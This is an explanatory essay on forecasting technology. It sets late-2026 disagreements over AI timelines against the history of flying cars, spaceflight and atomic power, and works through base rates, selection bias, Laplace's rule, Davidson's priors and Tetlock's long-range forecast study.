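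In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. He was talking about reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and somebody has to take responsibility for a diagnosis. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

### The disagreement in late 2026

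In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved his AI forecasts earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that he would previously have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that AI has become extremely good at mathematics because a proof can be checked, and that AI research is similar because a company can test whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that AI companies care more about what works than about new theory. He thinks that once AI can do the research, it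 will compress many years of progress into one. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year, mostly because of AI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which limits their productivity. He does not claim that they can replace office workers.

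In April, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, also moved its estimates earlier (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, everyone in the group thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Forecast dates for Mars missions and air taxis, by contrast, nearly always moved later.

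Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree about how much more progress better AI could make with a fixed supply of computer chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks progress will more likely than not speed up a lot once AI does all the research, but Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that.

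The Institute's panel gave later dates still. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall median is roughly 2057. That is about when their conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, and 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts answered in April and May, before most of the results in mathematics.

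Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no date. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In November, the three gave the example of medicine, where AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They also doubt Patel's generalisation from checkable problems to research as a whole. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

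### What flying cars and spaceflight say about AI

These forecasts refer to different stages. Patel predicts a demonstration, the first AI as good as the best experts. The panel predicts availability at a reasonable price, plus agreement among its members. Kapoor and colleagues write mostly about adoption. Part of the gap between 2030 and the 2050s therefore comes from differences in what is being predicted.

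The history of flying cars supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that adoption is slow, since the Aerocar worked and was certified but almost nobody bought one. Unlike flying cars, AI already has a great many paying customers, so this history is a better argument for slow adoption of AI in medicine or transport than in general. It gives little support to Erdil's and the panel's forecasts about AI capability, because inventors built flying cars early.

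Spaceflight is more relevant to capability. It stalled because the government stopped paying, and AI companies also need enormous sums. But the government lost interest in spaceflight once it had beaten the Soviet Union, while the revenue of AI companies is growing. I expect a similar stall only if investors withdraw before AI earns enough to replace their money. In 1969, NASA's planners assumed that what had worked for Apollo would work for Mars. Patel's argument has a similar weakness, the assumption that what worked for proofs will work in fields where nobody can quickly check the answer.

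The histories of flying cars and space travel have little bearing on Patel's claim that AI will soon automate AI research. A company that uses its own models for its own research does not need a licence, a runway or an outside buyer, so most of the obstacles to flying cars do not apply. Recent AI forecasts are better evidence, and panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress.

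Some of the disagreement will be settled soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Only the laundry forecast depends on a physical machine.

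## What past failures imply about a new prediction

People who doubt a new technology often cite old ones that disappointed. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity Isn't Going to Happen* is a typical example. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so quickly that it transforms human life. The article replies that people have expected paradise from every technology on that scale, and each one solved some problems and caused others. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

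1. Bold predictions about technology have mostly failed.
2. This prediction is bold.
3. So this prediction will probably fail.

If most bold predictions have failed and you know nothing else about a new one, you should expect it to fail too, just as you should expect a lottery ticket to lose. But we usually know more than that, and the meanings of "failed" and "bold" can change in the course of the argument.

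A prediction can fail because the event comes late or because it never comes. Simon's forecast failed because a computer beat the world chess champion 30 years after his 1967 deadline, but anyone who decided in 1967 that it would never happen was wrong too. A record of missed dates is good evidence that a new date is too early, but much weaker evidence that the technology will never arrive.

A prediction stops sounding bold once it comes true. Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth sounds obvious now. If we call only the unfulfilled predictions bold, then bold predictions have failed by definition. A fair test of whether bold predictions mostly fail would require someone to rate how bold each one was before knowing the outcome, but Arb's scorers already knew the outcomes when they rated difficulty.

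### Which predictions people remember

Flying cars are famous because they disappointed people, while satellite television, which Kahn and Wiener also predicted, gets little attention. Remembering the failures more than the successes makes bold predictions look less reliable than they are. Suppose forecasters made 100 bold predictions and 40 came true, and that people still talk about half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, because the other successes now seem ordinary. They would remember 30 failures and 4 successes and conclude that 88% of bold predictions fail, when the true figure is 60%.

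Selection also happens when people make the forecasts, because the earliest date gets the most attention. Suppose a technology will arrive in 2020 and a group of forecasters each predict the year. Their predictions average 2020 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, so about two-thirds fall between 2010 and 2030. A newspaper reports only the earliest date.

| Number of forecasters | Average signed error, all forecasts | Average signed error, earliest forecast |
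|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | +12 |
| 20 | 0 | +19 |
| 100 | 0 | +25 |

With 20 forecasters, the newspaper's date is 19 years too early on average, even though the forecasters as a group are unbiased. Someone who collected such articles about fifty technologies would conclude that forecasters are far too optimistic. The error grows with disagreement among forecasters. If the standard deviation were 20 years, every figure in the last column would double, so selection distorts the record most for the technologies that people understand least.

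Selection does not fully explain the failures, though. Albright and Mullins scored whole documents, not remembered examples, and still found that fewer than half of the forecasts succeeded. Von Braun's dates for Mars came from the engineers who had just landed astronauts on the Moon, not from a search for the earliest of many guesses, and they were still wrong by decades.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

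Some famous forecasts were too pessimistic. The best known is Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901, two years before he and his brother Orville flew, that people would not fly for a very long time. The remark exists in three versions.

| Version | Where it comes from | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Not for 50 years | Wilbur's speech in Paris, 5 November 1908 | −48 |
| Not within our lifetime | Wilbur's later written account | about −45, going by Orville's death in 1948 |
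| Not within a thousand years | Orville's memory | −998 |

The speech appears in Great Aviation Quotes, an online collection, and the other two versions appear in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, which notes that such phrases tend to grow over time. Time magazine has quoted the thousand-year version as Wilbur's own words. All three versions are recollections from after the brothers had flown, when the remark made a good story, so the exact size of the forecast's error is uncertain. Wilbur's own two versions agree on roughly half a century.

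Wilbur Wright was pessimistic because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves, and their next glider flew well. Wilbur knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive, but he had treated a fault that took a few months to fix as a sign of how hard the whole task was.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power has a better source. He spoke in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report published in *Nature* five days later, says he warned people who looked for power in changing one element into another that their hopes were "the merest moonshine". *The Times* had quoted him on 12 September as saying that such people were "talking moonshine", according to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction.

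According to the blog, Rutherford was discussing a particular method, firing protons at atoms with an accelerator. He was right that it used far more energy than it produced. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but too few hit one. The method that worked used neutrons, which have no electric charge and so reach the nucleus more easily. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction that same autumn, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

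The historian John Jenkin goes further, the blog reports, arguing that Rutherford suspected neutrons might work and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay the weapon he feared would follow. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not a sincere forecast. Rutherford was also speaking after some wild publicity, including a newspaper forecast that most people have forgotten, though they remember his. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* recounts that when his laboratory split the atom in 1932, the newspaper *Reynolds's* announced that the electrical power available to mankind might be multiplied 160 times.

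People select these stories too, because it is funny when a great expert is wrong about his own subject. The stories show that experts can be too cautious, but not how often they are. To estimate that, we need collections that include forgotten forecasts, and in Mullins's data the events that did happen came early about as often as late.

### One prediction in two reference classes

A base rate depends on which past cases we count. On 9 October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial, reprinted in part in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, mocked a failed flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. The newspaper argued that if evolution needed a thousand years to make a bird with rudimentary wings fly easily, and ten thousand for a bird with no wings, then engineers working with worse materials would need a million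 years or more. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The newspaper had used an outside view, but its past cases were evolving animals, which do not design anything.

If NASA predicted that people would land on Mars by 2040, we could compare that prediction with the record of NASA's major projects. NASA completed 49 of the 52 projects that GAO followed to completion or cancellation (94%), though often late. We could instead compare it with earlier plans to land people on Mars whose original dates have passed. Von Braun planned a landing for 1982, the first President Bush wanted one by 2019, Mars One promised one for 2023 and Musk promised one for 2024. None of the four landings happened.

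A Mars landing looks nearly certain when compared with the NASA projects in GAO's count and hopeless when compared with the four earlier Mars plans, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can each cite a base rate. But GAO's count covers only projects that already had a design and a committed date, and none of the four Mars plans got that far. A new plan therefore belongs with the old Mars plans until it has a design and a budget. After that, NASA's record of finishing projects, and of finishing them late, is a better guide to whether and when the landing will happen.

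Four failures are also weak evidence. If each plan had had a 50% chance of success, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance that all four failed. The plans weren't independent either, since both American government plans failed for lack of money.

Forecasters choosing a reference class must trade size against similarity. "All bold technology predictions" has thousands of members with little in common, while "crewed landings on Mars" has only a handful that are very alike. A sensible way to choose is to ask why the old cases failed and whether the new one has the same problem. Air taxis, for example, share the flying car's problems with noise, certification and places to land, but their passengers do not need to buy an aircraft or learn to fly. The flying car's record should therefore count against air taxis, but less than it would against another flying car.

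### Multiplying the stages

A prediction that people will widely use some new machine by a certain year requires a demonstration, then availability, then adoption. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that someone demonstrates it in time. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that customers can buy it in time, and if they can, a 30% chance that it becomes common:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, or about 10%

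Out of 1,000 such technologies, 700 would work, 350 would go on sale and 105 would become common.

Each chance after the first is *conditional*, meaning that it applies only to cases that passed the stage before. The 50% is the share of the 700 working machines that reach the market. The unconditional chance of reaching the market is 35%, which already includes the chance that the machine works. A forecaster who multiplied the unconditional figures would get 0.7 × 0.35 × 0.105, or under 3%, about a quarter of the right answer.

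The history of flying cars counts against predictions of wide use rather than predictions of a demonstration. If a forecaster predicts only a demonstration, the chance of success is 70%, and a sceptic who quotes the 10% chance of wide use is answering a different prediction. Once somebody has demonstrated the machine, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance of wide use rises from 10% to 15%. It would rise less if the demonstration came late, because the market would have less time to grow before the deadline.

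Two people can also agree on the product of two probabilities but disagree about each one. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, imagine two forecasters in 1997 who each give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. Once it was clear that the regime would survive, the first forecaster should have gone up to 90% and the second only to 20%. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, within the ten-year period.

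Anyone can make a prediction look hopeless by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a middling chance. This is especially misleading when the stages tend to succeed together. For example, a machine cheap enough to reach the market is also more likely to sell well. Three stages are still useful because real technologies have stopped at each of them.

### Estimating from the time already spent

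Sometimes all we know is how long people have tried without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first year every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is then 1 / (n + 2).

Researchers founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so they have been trying to match human intelligence for 70 years. If we count all 70 as failures, the chance of another failure next year is 71/72, the year after that 72/73, and so on. Over ten years, nearly everything cancels:

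71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. In general, the chance of success in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1).

Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found serious problems with the rule. The rule gives an ambitious research project an absurdly high chance of early success, 50% in the first year and 91% within the first ten. These early figures also depend on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%. After 70 years without success, the unit hardly matters, since counting in months gives a 12.5% chance for the next decade and counting in decades gives 11%.

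The choice of starting year matters much more. In 1901, someone counting from 1891, when the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made his first glides, would have estimated a 15% chance of powered flight within two years. Counting from 1799, when George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft, would have given 2%. The rule also treats years in which nobody tried as failures. Nobody has been building von Braun's ships since 1969, for example, so those years are evidence about the chance of getting the money but little evidence about the chance of landing.

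Davidson replaces the 50% with a more realistic chance for the first year, 1/N, and estimates it from reference classes. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next m years is m / (N + n + m − 1), which is Laplace's answer when N is 2. Davidson applied this formula to artificial general intelligence, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. In 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036.

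| Basis for the first-year chance | First-year chance | Chance of success by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 20% |
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4% |

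Even within a single class, the optimistic and cautious estimates differ threefold. The cautious estimate allows for selection bias, since the examples are fields that succeeded. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online discussion of the work, Davidson adds that even the quickest examples took more than 50 years on average, and that the list leaves out many failed projects.

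Davidson also counted effort instead of years. If the chance in the first year is 1/300, counting researchers' working years gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and counting computing power gives 15%, because both were growing fast and a decade would bring many more attempts than before. Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. It combines all three measures and reserves a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

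Past failures are also weaker evidence if the chance of success was low to begin with. If the chance in the first year was 1/300, 64 years without success lower the chance for the next year only to 1/364. The failures so far add little, so anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon must have expected from the beginning that it would take centuries.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a definite probability. The objection is fair about the precision of the numbers, which rest on judgement. The assumption that every year has the same chance matters less than it seems. Davidson tried a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades its yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

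The method's most important limitation is that it ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson published it in 2021, before ChatGPT, as a starting point for people to adjust when they looked at such evidence. For example, the 1/170 for mathematical conjectures is far too low now that AI is solving them.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Few researchers have collected long-range forecasts with probabilities attached and later checked them against events. Tetlock and colleagues did this with forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both times, the forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether 40 borders would change or regions break away. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

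Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions. Someone who always said no would have been right most of the time, so the study is a good test of the habit of expecting every bold prediction to fail. The table combines all three time spans, leaves out forecasts of exactly 50%, and counts each event once for every forecast about it.

| Forecasters | Right side of 50% | Always saying no | Events they gave more than 50% |
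|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 96% | 92% | 51 of 69 |
| Generalists, nuclear questions | 94% | 94% | 46 of 111 |
| Border specialists | 90% | 87% | 56 of 152 |
| Generalists, border questions | 89% | 86% | 110 of 324 |

The nuclear specialists did only four percentage points better than a sceptic who always predicts that nothing will happen, but they predicted about three-quarters of the events that did happen. Of the events they called more likely than not, 77% happened, compared with 55% for the generalists, so they were not simply predicting nuclear weapons everywhere. On borders, the specialists had no real advantage.

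Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. The nuclear specialists' Brier score, where 0 is perfect, was 0.02 for five-year forecasts and 0.05 for 25-year ones, which was still better than the score of about 0.12 from giving every country a zero chance over 25 years. Error grew two and a half times as fast on border questions as on nuclear ones.

The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period got longer. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays the same, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower probabilities for longer periods than this formula implies. People who doubt that a technology will arrive in the next few years can therefore underestimate its chance of arriving in the next few decades.

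Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a related paper, suggests that many of the questions were easy. In 1997 the specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%, so a single nuclear attack in that decade could have reversed part of the ranking.

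Forecasting whether Pakistan will test a bomb involves a known technology and a government that badly wants it, so the result is most relevant to forecasts about programmes that already have money and a working design. It is weak evidence that anyone can foresee inventions 25 years ahead.

### What to adjust, and by how much

Suppose a company says it is 90% sure that it will be selling a new machine in four years. Past delays support a later date. Dams took 45% longer than planned, and a similar delay would mean about six years for the machine. SpaceX's new hardware took about three times as long as promised, which would mean twelve. The evidence does not justify a range narrower than six to twelve years.

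Alternatively, a forecaster can keep the date and lower the confidence. Kahn and Wiener were about 90% sure of the predictions on their list, and 45% came true. Buehler's students were 74% sure they would finish their assignments on time, and 37% did. In both cases, about half as many things happened as people expected, so the company's 90% might become 45%. Moving the date back as well would correct for the same optimism twice, because the company is more likely to meet a later date than the original one.

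These corrections apply to people who promise something or describe a future that excites them. They do not automatically apply to panels of outsiders, whose recent forecasts mostly put AI advances later than they happened. In the Army study, forecasts about physical technologies scored about a quarter lower than those about information technologies, so a promise about a vehicle needs a larger correction than one about software.

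Facts about the particular case can justify lowering the 45% to 5%, but general pessimism cannot. Suppose that a lack of funding is ten times as common among predictions that fail as among those that succeed. A 45% chance is odds of 9 to 11. If the company has no funding, the odds become 9 to 110, or about 8%. If it instead has a working prototype, and prototypes are three times as common among the successes, the odds become 27 to 11, or about 71%. Both ratios are invented, and measuring them would require a list of proposals that includes the unfunded ones.
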